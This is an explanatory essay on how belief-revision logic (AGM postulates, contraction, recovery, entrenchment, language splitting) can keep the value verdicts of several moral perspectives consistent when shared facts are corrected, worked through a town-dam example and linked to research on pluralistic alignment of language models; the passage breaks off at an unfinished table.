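# Keeping value judgments consistent when shared facts are revised

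## The problem, a worked case and the basic terms

Belief revision is the study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) dates the subject to the mid-1980s, when computer scientists' procedures for updating databases came together with philosophers' accounts of how rational people change their minds. Most of the theory deals with one agent and one set of factual beliefs.

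The problem is harder when several sets of values rely on the same facts, as with a town council whose members have different moral outlooks, or an AI model that can answer a question from more than one moral standpoint. If somebody corrects one of the shared facts, some value judgments should reverse, some should lose their support, and some should stay unchanged. This combined problem seems to have no literature of its own. Logicians have worked out how factual corrections should spread, and machine-learning researchers have found ways to make a model express different values, so an account of the combined problem has to draw on both fields.

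### The dam

Suppose a town is considering a dam, and everyone in the debate accepts four factual sentences:

- p: household bills will fall
- s: the salmon run will survive
- c: the villagers consented
- t: the valley is public land

Three perspectives use these facts, each with its own rules. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Perspective | Rules | Given p, s, c, t | After learning ¬s | After also withdrawing c |
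|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | p ∧ s → approve | approve | no verdict until recomputed | no verdict until recomputed |
| Stewardship | s → approve; ¬s → oppose | approve | oppose | oppose |
| Rights | c ∨ t → approve | approve | approve | approve, on t alone |

At the start, all three perspectives yield approval. Then a new fish survey shows that the salmon will not get past the dam. The town drops s and accepts ¬s. It keeps p, c and t, since the survey has no bearing on them.

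The stewardship verdict reverses, because stewardship has a rule for this case. The welfare rule behind the old approval required both lower bills and surviving salmon, so keeping that approval would be a mistake. Switching straight to opposition would also be a mistake, because no welfare rule makes the dam wrong if the salmon die. A new welfare verdict requires weighing the bills against the fish, which takes information about how much each outcome matters and how likely it is. Yes-or-no rules cannot express that information. The rights verdict stands, because the rights rule does not depend on the salmon.

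Some weeks later the town clerk finds that nobody can produce the signed consent forms. This does not show that the villagers refused, so the town withdraws c without accepting ¬c. The rights verdict still stands, because public ownership of the valley is enough by itself. If the town later had to give up t as well, the approval would lapse.

In this example, "approve" and "oppose" are always judgments from a particular perspective. The town's records can therefore include opposition from the stewardship perspective and approval from the rights perspective without contradiction.

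### Facts, value principles, verdicts and perspectives

A *fact* here is a sentence about the world that the system accepts as true. It can be mistaken, as s was. The *shared factual base* is the set of such sentences, or of probabilities in a numerical treatment, that every perspective is meant to use. A *value principle* is a standing rule that links facts to a judgment, such as "if the salmon run fails, the dam is wrong". A *perspective* is a set of value principles, or a preference ordering over outcomes, applied to the shared factual base. A *verdict* is the value conclusion that follows from one perspective and the current facts.

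On these definitions, a verdict has no standing apart from what supports it. Belief revision theory has a similar category for factual beliefs. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but only because of the belief about Shakespeare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such beliefs "merely derived" and describes models in which they are removed automatically once the basic beliefs no longer support them. Treating verdicts the same way goes beyond that theory but is a natural extension of it.

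The line between facts and values is not always clear. Of the four sentences about the dam, c is the hardest to classify, because people can agree on what happened at the village meeting and still disagree about whether it amounted to consent.

### Revision, update and contraction

A factual base can change for different reasons, and the reason affects the verdicts.

*Revision* is the response to learning that a belief was wrong. The agent adds the new sentence and removes whatever it must to keep its beliefs consistent. The standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who in 1985 set out postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. The fish survey is a case of revision. *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, by Lang and van der Torre, describes another, in which a diner wants the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and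 no longer wants it.

*Update* is the response to learning that the world has changed. Lang and van der Torre's example is a person who wants an afternoon walk until it starts to rain. Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguished update from revision in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). They reserve "revision" for new information about a static world and argue that the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they can describe update.

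In the update version of the dam case, the salmon run was healthy when the council voted, but a disease destroyed it the following year. Stewardship now yields opposition to the dam in both versions, but the judgment about last year differs. The council's approval rested on a falsehood from the beginning if the survey corrected an old error, but was right at the time if the disease is new. One remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Katsuno and Mendelzon, is to attach a time to every sentence, so that "the salmon run is healthy, last year" can stay in the base next to "the salmon run is gone, this year".

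Revision and update also differ in what else the agent should conclude. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, describes an observer outside two closed rooms who believes that the lights are either both on or both off. Suppose nobody has entered, and a photograph shows that the light in room B is on. By revision, the observer should conclude that the light in room A is on too. Suppose instead that the observer watches a robot enter room B, where a motion sensor switches on the light if it was off. The robot's visit is no evidence about room A, so by update the observer should leave open whether the light there is on. The same difference can arise in the river case. If the town believed that trout do well wherever salmon do, a corrected salmon survey casts doubt on whether the trout are doing well, while a disease that kills only salmon does not.

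The logical gap between the two operations may be smaller than these examples suggest. Under revision, a new sentence that is compatible with the old beliefs leaves all of them in place. Update guarantees this only if the agent already believed the new sentence. That difference explains the example of the two rooms, and Bonanno shows that only one other axiom separates revision from the stricter version of update. Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI, according to *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994). Still, a system that receives only the sentence "the salmon run will not survive" cannot determine which operation to apply without information about whether somebody has found an error or reported an event.

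*Contraction* means giving up a sentence without accepting its negation, as when an agent loses a reason for believing something but does not learn that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a reader who learned from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then hears that the book is a novel. The reader should stop believing that Cleopatra had a child, but has no grounds for believing that she was childless. Contraction was also the appropriate response to the missing consent forms.

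Contraction and revision can produce different judgments from the same perspective. Suppose the town had discovered only that the original salmon study was worthless, with no new survey to replace it. Then it would hold neither s nor ¬s, so neither stewardship rule would apply, and the stewardship approval would lapse instead of turning into opposition. A system that treats every withdrawn fact as false would wrongly derive opposition here.

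### Pluralistic models

A *pluralistic model* is an AI model built to represent several value perspectives instead of one. Work on such models grew partly out of dissatisfaction with the usual training of large language models, the kind behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training moves the model toward the ones they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats human disagreement as noise. They define three modes of pluralism:

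- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: given a question and a requested value, culture or school of thought, the model produces an answer that is consistent with the request or follows from it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In the example of Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model expresses it 70% of the time.

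An Overton-pluralistic model asked about the dam would present the approvals and objections together. A steerable model would give the rights verdict to a user who asked for it, and a distributional model would approve about as often as the townspeople do. Researchers have studied these modes unevenly. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed work available through mid-October 2026 and found 29 papers that specified a mode and a real human population to measure against. Sorting these papers by mode and type of population gave 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton.

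None of the three definitions requires the perspectives to assume the same facts. Sorensen and colleagues separate *correct* answers, which people can conclusively verify or almost everyone accepts, from *reasonable* ones. But their reasonable answers include those supported by suggestive, inconclusive evidence, so the Overton window can contain factual disputes as well as moral ones. Before the fish survey, a model could properly present "the salmon will survive" and "the salmon will die" as two views. After the survey it should not. Likewise, a steerable model could satisfy the definition while assuming s when it answers for welfare and ¬s when it answers for stewardship. Unless shared facts are required as well, a correction might be applied to one perspective and not another.

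It can also be hard to tell which perspective a model is applying. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of language models across organizational decisions, measured both how closely models followed an organization's policy and whether their decisions were accurate. In one domain, models had similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the policy. Similarly, in the dam case, a model could use the rights rule to answer every request for the stewardship view before the survey, and its verdicts would all look correct until s changed.

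### How developers give a model a perspective

Wu and Bodhwani sort the methods by whether the values enter through the model's input, its learned parameters, or a later step that combines several outputs.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared several of these methods on the same task. They used 152 value profiles from a survey of US adults, each with scores for 19 values such as achievement, security and tolerance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then gave advice in situations where values conflict. *Prompting* meant either describing the person's full profile in the text given to the model or naming only the values that mattered most to that person in that situation. *Activation steering* meant computing a direction in the model's internal activations that separates text expressing a value from text that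 does not, then adding this direction to the activations while the model wrote. *Fine-tuning* meant training a small add-on set of weights for each value without changing the original weights.

They then measured how well the ranking of values in each answer matched the person's own ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The unmodified model scored 0.13. A prompt with the full profile raised this to 0.29, and the targeted prompt raised it to 0.37. Steering alone reached 0.34 and fine-tuning alone reached 0.38. Adding the targeted prompt raised steering to 0.48 and fine-tuning to 0.52.

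These scores are moderate, and the methods somewhat weakened the answers' reasoning. An automatic judge's rating of the answers' logic fell from about 4.0 out of 5 for the unmodified model to 3.4 for fine-tuning with the prompt and 3.2 for steering with the prompt. Human raters scored the fine-tuned answers higher, at 3.9. People also noticed less of a change in values than one might expect from the rankings. On a six-point scale, they rated the targeted values only 0.19 points more prominent in the prompted answers than in the unmodified ones.

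*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to represent several perspectives at once. Steering one answer in several directions made the text unstable and diluted the values, so the system writes a separate steered answer for each relevant value, and another model combines them according to the chosen mode. The pool of 31 values includes truthfulness as well as values such as tradition, karma and fairness, so answers from different perspectives can differ in how truthful they are.

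Another approach uses separate models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism as a system in which a base model works with models specialized for particular communities, and a further model summarizes their contributions. The paper's own method instead trains a single small model to give several views directly.

The choice of method affects where a developer has to correct a fact. With prompting, every perspective starts from the same weights, and the developer can put the corrected fact into every prompt. Steering and fine-tuning alter computations that may also carry the model's factual knowledge, and neither method guarantees that only the values change. Separate models store facts separately, so correcting one does not change the others.

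## Revision postulates applied to facts and value principles

A system needs a standard for what to conclude after a developer enters a corrected fact, and AGM supplies part of one. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, report that AGM's originators offered postulates instead of a method because they thought there was probably no single best way to revise beliefs.

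### The eight postulates

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that is closed under logical consequence, meaning K contains everything that follows from it. Cn(X) is the set of all consequences of X. K + φ is the result of adding the sentence φ to K and drawing all the consequences, even if they include a contradiction. K∗φ is the revision of K by φ, and K ÷ φ is the contraction of K by φ.

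In the table, K contains the sentences p, s, c and t and their consequences. The survey leads the town to revise K by ¬s. Some rows also use g, "there are graves in the valley", on which the town has no opinion yet.

| Postulate | In words | In the dam case |
|---|---|---|
| K∗1: K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ) | The revised beliefs include all their consequences. | If the town holds p and ¬s, it also holds p ∧ ¬s. |
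| K∗2: φ ∈ K∗φ | The agent accepts the new sentence. | The town believes ¬s. |
| K∗3: K∗φ ⊆ K + φ | The agent adds nothing that the old beliefs and φ do not entail. | On learning g, the town may not leap to "the graves are ancient". |
| K∗4: if ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K∗φ | A compatible sentence removes nothing. | On learning g, the town keeps p, s, c and t. |
| K∗5: K∗φ is inconsistent only if φ is a contradiction | Revision restores consistency. | The town cannot hold both s and ¬s. |
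| K∗6: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K∗φ = K∗ψ | Wording makes no difference. | ¬(p ∧ s) and ¬p ∨ ¬s have the same effect. |
| K∗7: K∗(φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ) + ψ | Learning two things together yields no more than revising by one and adding the other. | A report of ¬s ∧ g supports nothing beyond what ¬s, followed by g, would support. |
| K∗8: if ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ) + ψ ⊆ K∗(φ ∧ ψ) | It also yields no less, provided the first revision did not rule out the other sentence. | Since ¬s gives no reason to deny g, the joint report supports everything that the two steps would. |

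The Levi identity, K∗φ = (K ÷ ¬φ) + φ, defines revision as contraction followed by expansion. To revise by ¬s, the town first gives up s and then adds ¬s.

Most of these conditions have critics. Fermé and Hansson (2018), in *Criticism of the Model*, quote the complaint that K∗2 makes an agent "totally trusting" about new information. In the town's case, K∗2 applies only once the council has decided to believe the survey. Fermé and Hansson also give a counterexample to K∗4. Valentina believes that her husband loves her and has no view on whether he is unfaithful. When she learns that he is, she stops believing that he loves her, although the two sentences are logically compatible.

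Parikh (1999) objects to K∗7 in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*. Suppose you believe that the road is clear and, more firmly, that your grandmother is not taking flying lessons. You hear that either the road is blocked or she is taking lessons, and conclude that the road is blocked. Later you hear that either the road is clear or she is taking lessons, and conclude that it is clear. Together the two messages entail that she is taking lessons, and you would have believed this if you had heard them as a single message.

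A bigger problem for the dam case is that the postulates protect little of what was already believed. One rule adds any sentence compatible with K, but when the new sentence contradicts K, it discards K entirely and keeps only the consequences of the new sentence. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) point out in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* that this rule satisfies all eight postulates. A town that followed it would respond to the fish survey by discarding what it knew about household bills.

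### Belief sets and belief bases

To express the value principles, let r mean "building the dam is right", as judged from one perspective, and ¬r mean "building the dam is wrong". The welfare rule is then p ∧ s → r, the stewardship rules are s → r and ¬s → ¬r, and the rights rule is c ∨ t → r.

Suppose each perspective stores its facts and values together as a logically closed set, as in AGM. Before the survey, the three sets are identical, because each contains p, s, c, t and r, and these five sentences entail every rule of every perspective. For example, the welfare rule follows from r alone, and ¬s → ¬r follows from s. A revision procedure that uses only the closed set must therefore give all three perspectives the same result, although the survey should lead to a different result for each.

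A *belief base*, which stores an agent's basic beliefs without closing them under consequence, avoids this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Stewardship should work like Bob's base, storing s with the two rules and deriving r from them.

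AGM can imitate this by giving Abe and Bob different selection mechanisms, which decide what to remove from the same closed set. But then the mechanism has to store the information about what depends on what. Bases are also more practical, because a base can be short, while a closed set is infinite in most formal languages. Almeida and Casals (2026) argue in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory of base revision is now mature enough to build into working agents, though they note that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

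### The dispute over recovery

AGM has separate postulates for contraction. The most disputed is *recovery*: K ⊆ (K ÷ φ) + φ. If an agent gives up φ and then accepts it again, every original belief should come back. Recovery was supposed to guarantee that contraction removes no more beliefs than necessary.

The recovery postulate can restore too many beliefs. Suppose the town relied on one old study for its beliefs that the salmon would survive (s) and that the trout would survive (u). The study turns out to be worthless, so the town gives up even s ∨ u, the belief that at least one of the species would survive. Later a reliable observer reports that at least one will, without saying which. Recovery then restores both s and u, because contraction by s ∨ u has to leave conditionals such as (s ∨ u) → s in place. The stewardship approval returns although nobody has any evidence about salmon.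 The Cleopatra case has the same structure, since learning that Cleopatra had a child would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter.

Fermé and Hansson set out the main replies. Makinson argued that the counterexamples rely on one belief being held only because of another, a dependence that a closed set does not record. He considered recovery acceptable for a "naked" theory, which has no such structure. Sven Ove Hansson answered that actual human beliefs always have this structure, so nobody has intuitions about naked theories. In *Recovery Recovered* (2000), Glaister instead blamed the way the examples are described, because people who say they are giving up "Cleopatra had a child" usually mean to give up more than that sentence. *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition* rejects recovery even for naked theories, on the ground that a smaller closed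 set can have the same informational value as a larger one.

For a shared factual base, the dispute over recovery matters mainly when a system withdraws a fact and later gets part of it back, as might happen with the consent forms. If the town stores s and u as separate sentences, contraction by s ∨ u removes both, and adding s ∨ u later restores neither. Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, recalls a theorem that revision defined by the Levi identity satisfies K∗1 to K∗6 even if the contraction does not satisfy recovery.

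### Merged theories or a shared base

A system with several perspectives can be organized in two obvious ways. In a *merged design*, each perspective has its own theory containing facts and values, and the system revises each theory whenever a correction arrives. In a *shared-base design*, the system revises one factual base B, then derives the verdicts of perspective i from B and that perspective's principles Vᵢ.

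AGM allows the merged design to accept a new fact by dropping a value principle. A possible world here is any assignment of true or false to all of p, s, c, t and r. Aravanis and colleagues describe Katsuno and Mendelzon's result that a procedure satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it ranks the worlds by plausibility, puts those that fit the current beliefs first, and accepts whatever holds in the most plausible worlds where the new sentence is true. The stewardship theory fits just one world, in which all five sentences are true. The other worlds can be ranked by how many of the five truth values they change, which seems a natural way to measure minimal change. The most plausible world without salmon then changes only s, so r remains true there. The world that the stewardship rules require changes both s and r, so it ranks as less plausible.

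After this revision, the stewardship theory contains ¬s and r, so the dam is approved even though it kills the salmon, and the theory no longer contains the rule ¬s → ¬r. A different ranking would have kept the rule and reversed the verdict, but the postulates don't favor that ranking.

Merged theories can also come to disagree about the facts. Suppose an engineer shows that the fish ladder the salmon need would use up all the savings on household bills, so that p and s cannot both be true. The welfare theory might give up s, while the stewardship theory gives up p, keeps s and continues to approve. Both revisions can satisfy the AGM postulates. Freund and Lehmann observe that wherever the revision symbol appears more than once in a postulate, it applies to the same theory each time, so the postulates hardly constrain how two different theories respond to the same sentence.

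Their own remedy is a ninth postulate, under which any two theories that contradict φ become identical after revision by φ. This would give the perspectives common facts, but it would also give them common values, since any two theories containing s would agree on everything after revision by ¬s.

The shared-base design gives the intended results more simply. The survey changes B from {p, s, c, t} to {p, ¬s, c, t}, and each perspective applies its own rules to the revised base. When the engineer's finding forces a choice between p and s, the system makes that choice once for all perspectives.

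### The five requirements

The shared-base design suggests a standard that could also apply to other systems. Let F be the set of factual sentences and φ any consistent sentence in F. The revised base B∗φ is formed by contracting B by ¬φ and then adding φ.

1. *Common facts*: Cn(B∗φ ∪ Vᵢ) ∩ F = Cn(B∗φ) ∩ F, for every perspective i. Each perspective has exactly the factual conclusions of the revised base.
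2. *Fixed principles*: Vᵢ is the same after the revision as before it.
3. *No unsupported verdicts*: perspective i retains or adopts a verdict v only if v ∈ Cn(B∗φ ∪ Vᵢ).
4. *No needless loss*: if the contraction removes a sentence b from B, then some set B′, lying between B ÷ ¬φ and B, does not entail ¬φ but does entail it once b is added. Any verdict that still follows from B∗φ and Vᵢ stands.
5. *Order independence*: Cn((B ∪ Vᵢ) ⊛ φ) = Cn(B∗φ ∪ Vᵢ), where ⊛ is the revision that the system performs after adopting the perspective. Revising and then adopting gives the same result as adopting and then revising.

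No single source contains this list. The postulate of common facts most closely resembles a condition that Aravanis and colleagues discuss, which requires two theories that share a self-contained part to revise that part in the same way. Their weaker alternative lets the rest of a theory influence how the shared part changes, and a factual base for several perspectives has to rule out that influence.

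Fixed principles adapts Makinson's *screened revision*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this procedure protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any new sentence that conflicts with them. Making the principles core beliefs would stop the merged design from discarding them, but it would not prevent unsupported verdicts. For example, a merged welfare theory could be revised to include ¬s and still contain both the rule p ∧ s → r and the verdict r, because the rule does not forbid approval when the salmon die.

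The third requirement comes from André Fuhrmann's *filtering condition*, under which an agent who retracts a belief should also give up anything believed "just because" of it. In *Just Because*, Rott gives this phrase two precise meanings. In the narrow sense, an agent believes ψ just because of φ if ψ no longer follows when φ is deleted from the base. By this test, the welfare approval depends on s, but the rights approval does not depend on c, since t also supports it. In the wider sense, ψ depends on φ if no part of the base entails ψ without also entailing φ.

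Rott considers the wider meaning more adequate. In the dam example, if the town had stored s along with "the fisheries model is sound" and "if the model is sound, the salmon will survive", deleting s alone would have no effect, because the other two sentences would still entail it. The welfare approval would therefore not depend on s under the narrow test, but it would under the wider one. A proper contraction would also have to remove one of the other two sentences.

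A system could satisfy the third requirement by withdrawing every verdict after every correction, which the fourth guards against. The fourth requirement's formula for base sentences is Hansson's *relevance* postulate. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* gives part of the rationale, which is that acquiring information takes resources, so an agent should lose as little of it as possible. On closed belief sets, relevance is equivalent to recovery, given the other basic contraction postulates. The two are not equivalent on bases, which is another reason to state the requirement for B.

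Order independence resembles an axiom of Parikh's, that two pieces of information about unrelated subjects should have the same effect in either order. But facts and principles are related, so order independence has to be stated as a separate requirement. For example, one user might ask a model for the stewardship view and then mention the fish survey, while another mentions the survey first. The merged design that counted changed sentences would approve of the dam for the first user, but for the second it would apply the stewardship rules to ¬s and oppose the dam.

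### Why the principles must not entail facts

The shared-base design satisfies common facts only if the principles have no factual consequences. A developer can easily break this condition by accident, for example by caching the stewardship verdict, so that V contains both r ("building is right") and ¬s → ¬r ("if the salmon die, building is wrong"). Building cannot be both right and wrong, so together these entail s, the factual claim that the salmon survive.

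If the town only withdraws s because the old study was worthless, B no longer contains s, but s can still be derived in the stewardship perspective, so the perspectives differ on a fact. Adding ¬s is worse because B and V then contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including both r and ¬r. The system can restore consistency only by changing V or by excluding the survey from the stewardship perspective, and either would violate a requirement.

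So Vᵢ must entail no factual sentence except logical truths. This is also enough to guarantee common facts. Suppose B∗φ and Vᵢ together entail a factual sentence f. Then Vᵢ alone entails "if everything in B∗φ is true, so is f". That conditional is factual, so it must be a logical truth, which means that B∗φ alone entails f.

The condition holds exactly when all the principles can be satisfied together under every combination of facts. Conflicting principles can fail this test, as cached verdicts do. Suppose stewardship also had the rule c → r, "if the villagers consented, building is right". If the villagers consent and the salmon die, the principles then require both r and ¬r, so together they entail that if the villagers consented, the salmon will survive. Nobody who holds both principles believes this. They have just not decided which should prevail. If consent should, the remedy is to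 replace ¬s → ¬r with ¬s ∧ ¬c → ¬r. Many real moral outlooks probably contain conflicts like this, and a developer would have to resolve them, or find a way to represent exceptions, before the requirements could hold.

### When judgments push back on principles

Fixed principles is the requirement that moral philosophers are most likely to reject. Suppose the town finds graves in the valley. The discovery contradicts nothing, and the rights rule c ∨ t → r does not mention graves, so the approval stands. Some people who accepted the rule would surely feel that flooding the valley is now wrong and conclude that the rule was too simple. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called the goal of such adjustments *reflective equilibrium*. A person works back and forth between general principles and firm judgments about cases, revising either, until they fit together.

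There is a strong argument for letting an agent revise its principles in light of its judgments. Hardly anyone can write down complete principles in advance, and people often discover what they left out when they meet a surprising case. An agent that could never revise its principles this way could not learn from such cases.

But it matters which sentence is revised. Someone who firmly judges that the dam is right, and who accepts ¬s → ¬r, can respond to ¬s by changing the judgment, changing the principle, or refusing to believe the survey. Reflective equilibrium supports changing the principle in some cases, but refusing to believe the survey is wishful thinking. The merged design is flawed because it changed the principle as a result of how it counted sentences, without anyone having reconsidered anything.

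Requirement 2 can therefore allow for reflective equilibrium if changing a principle is a separate operation from correcting a fact. The facts are revised first, and each perspective's verdicts are derived. Someone who holds that perspective may then find a verdict unacceptable and amend Vᵢ. For a model that represents other people's values, the advantage is that those people make the decision. The amended principles would have to pass the test for factual consequences again.

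The logic of such amendments is less settled. AGM grew partly out of attempts to formalize changes in legal norms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people applying it to norms have found it needs extensive modification. Governatori and Rotolo, for example, added explicit times to their model of legislation to handle retroactive changes. If the town amended the rights rule, it would likewise have to decide whether last year's approval was now wrong too. A fixed Vᵢ is also a poor way to represent the values of someone who puts judgments about cases first and regards principles as rough summaries of them.

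### Language splitting

Parikh's main proposal addresses the earlier problem, in which a town loses beliefs about its bills when it learns something about its fish. He *splits* a theory by dividing its basic sentences into separate groups, such that the whole theory follows from statements that each use only one group. Every theory has a unique finest splitting, which amounts to a list of its unrelated subjects. Parikh's axiom P then requires that information about one subject not change beliefs about the others. The factual theory of the dam splits into four subjects, p, s, c and t, so learning ¬s cannot change beliefs about the other three.

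The AGM postulates do not guarantee this, but they are compatible with it. Parikh proved that some revision procedure satisfies axiom P together with the six basic postulates, and Aravanis and colleagues cite a later proof for all eight postulates. Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, show how to modify AGM operations so that they meet Parikh's criterion.

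Principles that mention both facts and values limit this protection, because they join the two vocabularies. Suppose the town knew only that at least one benefit would occur, p ∨ s, and suppose the stewardship verdict depended on s. Then p, s and r all belong to one subject. If the town learns that neither benefit will occur, axiom P protects c and t but allows the stewardship rules to disappear. The procedure in Parikh's proof would delete them, since it replaces everything in an affected subject with the new information. If a theory does not split at all, the axiom has no effect. Aravanis (2023) tries to overcome this limitation with a different notion of relevance.

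In the original dam case, Axiom P gives the wrong result for a merged theory. The theory is the logical closure of p, s, c, t and r, and it splits into five subjects, with r separate from s. Axiom P therefore requires the stewardship theory to keep r when it is revised by ¬s, and so to abandon ¬s → ¬r, a mistake that AGM permits but does not require.

Parikh recognizes that the result depends on which sentences count as basic. In his example, a parent believes that two children who went to a movie together are still together and not yet home. If "they are together" is basic, the parent keeps that belief on learning that one child is home, and concludes that both are. Similarly, treating "the dam is right if and only if the salmon survive" as basic, in place of r, would preserve the stewardship principle and reverse the verdict. But someone has to make that choice for every principle, and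 the logic does not determine which choice is correct.

Keeping values out of the theory only partly removes the difficulty. If the town believes s and "if the salmon survive, the trout will survive", its closed theory contains u. Under axiom P, salmon and trout count as separate subjects, so the town would keep u after the survey even if it had no other reason to believe it. If the town instead stores only s and the conditional in a base and derives u from them, it loses u when it gives up s.

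## Entrenchment: which beliefs give way, once and repeatedly

The AGM postulates require an agent to give something up when a new sentence contradicts its beliefs, but they usually don't determine which belief should go. In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed deciding this by *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea was that beliefs with more explanatory power are more worth keeping, so a law of nature should normally outrank a single observation.

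When several perspectives use the same facts, the entrenchment ordering can determine whether a perspective drops a verdict along with the reason for it, and whether the perspectives still agree on the facts after a correction.

### The five conditions and the contraction rule

Write φ ≤ ψ for "φ is at most as entrenched as ψ", and φ < ψ for "φ is less entrenched than ψ". Gärdenfors's conditions are:

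| Condition | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ. | Comparisons chain together. |
| Dominance | If φ entails ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. | A belief is never harder to give up than its consequences. |
| Conjunctiveness | φ ≤ φ ∧ ψ or ψ ≤ φ ∧ ψ. | An agent can give up "φ and ψ" by giving up just one of them. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then φ ∉ K exactly when φ ≤ ψ for every ψ. | Sentences the agent does not believe are at the bottom. |
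| Maximality | If ψ ≤ φ for every ψ, then φ is a logical truth. | Only logical truths are at the top. |

Dominance and conjunctiveness together make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its weaker part. This fact does most of the work below.

The contraction rule says what survives when the agent gives up φ:

ψ ∈ K ÷ φ exactly when ψ ∈ K and either φ < φ ∨ ψ or φ is a logical truth.

The last clause covers a special case. Nobody can give up a logical truth, so an agent who tries to do so keeps everything.

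The reason for comparing φ with φ ∨ ψ instead of with ψ is clearer in terms of possible worlds. According to *Logical tools for handling change in agent-based systems* (2008), a sentence is more entrenched the farther one has to go from the agent's current beliefs to reach a world where it is false. The sentence φ ∨ ψ is false only where φ and ψ are both false, so the rule keeps ψ if ψ is true in all the nearest worlds where φ is false.

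Suppose the nearest world without the villagers' consent is at distance 1, the nearest world without salmon is at distance 2, and the nearest world without either is at distance 3. Then c has entrenchment 1, s has 2 and s ∨ c has 3. If the town gives up s, it keeps c, even though c is less entrenched than s, because s is less entrenched than s ∨ c. This is the right result, since a mistake about fish is no reason to doubt the consent forms.

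Rott proposed a simpler rule, *severe withdrawal*, which keeps ψ only if φ < ψ. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) calls it more intuitive, and notes that the disputed recovery postulate can justify the standard rule. But severe withdrawal would make the town give up c along with s. More generally, of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds this highly implausible, because a scholar should be able to change her mind about where her car is parked without changing it about who wrote *The Tempest*, and vice versa. Lindström and Rabinowicz recommended neither rule, and held that any reasonable contraction should fall between the two.

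### When a verdict outlives its reason

Take the merged stewardship theory again, in which the approval r rests only on s. Whether r survives the loss of s depends on two sentences:

- s ∨ r, which is equivalent to ¬s → r: "if the salmon die, building is right anyway"
- s ∨ ¬r, which is equivalent to ¬s → ¬r: the stewardship rule against building

Together these sentences are equivalent to s, so s is exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two. That leaves three possible orderings.

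| Ordering | After giving up s | After also accepting ¬s |
|---|---|---|
| s < s ∨ r, with s ∨ ¬r level with s | The verdict stays and the rule ¬s → ¬r goes. | approve |
| s < s ∨ ¬r, with s ∨ r level with s | The rule stays and the verdict goes. | oppose |
| both level with s | Both go. | no verdict |

Only in the first ordering does the system keep the verdict after giving up the reason for it. The merged design that counted changed sentences had this ordering, because it treated a world where only the salmon die as closer than one where the verdict changes too. The same thing happens whenever r itself is more entrenched than s, because dominance puts s ∨ r at least as high as r. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by ranking sentences by how often the system has used them.

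The second ordering gives the result that stewardship requires. A developer can get it just by ranking the rule ¬s → ¬r above s, which fits Gärdenfors's preference for laws over single observations.

But ranking principles above facts is not enough for welfare. The welfare rule, p ∧ s → r, is true in every world where the salmon die, whether or not building is right there, so the rule allows all three orderings, including the one that keeps the old approval. Welfare should give no verdict at this point, which requires the third ordering.

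The first ordering is correct for the rights perspective. Consent and public ownership still support the approval after the salmon are gone, so "building is right anyway" should be more entrenched than s. Where s ∨ r belongs therefore depends on the perspective, and a single ordering of all factual and evaluative sentences would give at least one of the three perspectives the wrong verdict.

### Different rankings lead to different facts

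Giving each perspective its own ordering would cause trouble if the orderings also differed on purely factual sentences.

Accepting the engineer's finding that p and s cannot both be true means giving up p ∧ s, which is as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and s. The contraction rule keeps p exactly when s < p, and keeps s exactly when p < s. If p and s are equally entrenched, it removes both.

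Suppose the power company's price forecast is trusted more than the fish study under welfare, less under stewardship, and equally under rights. Suppose also that under all three, the least likely possibility is that both are wrong.

| Perspective | Ranking | Facts after the engineer's report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
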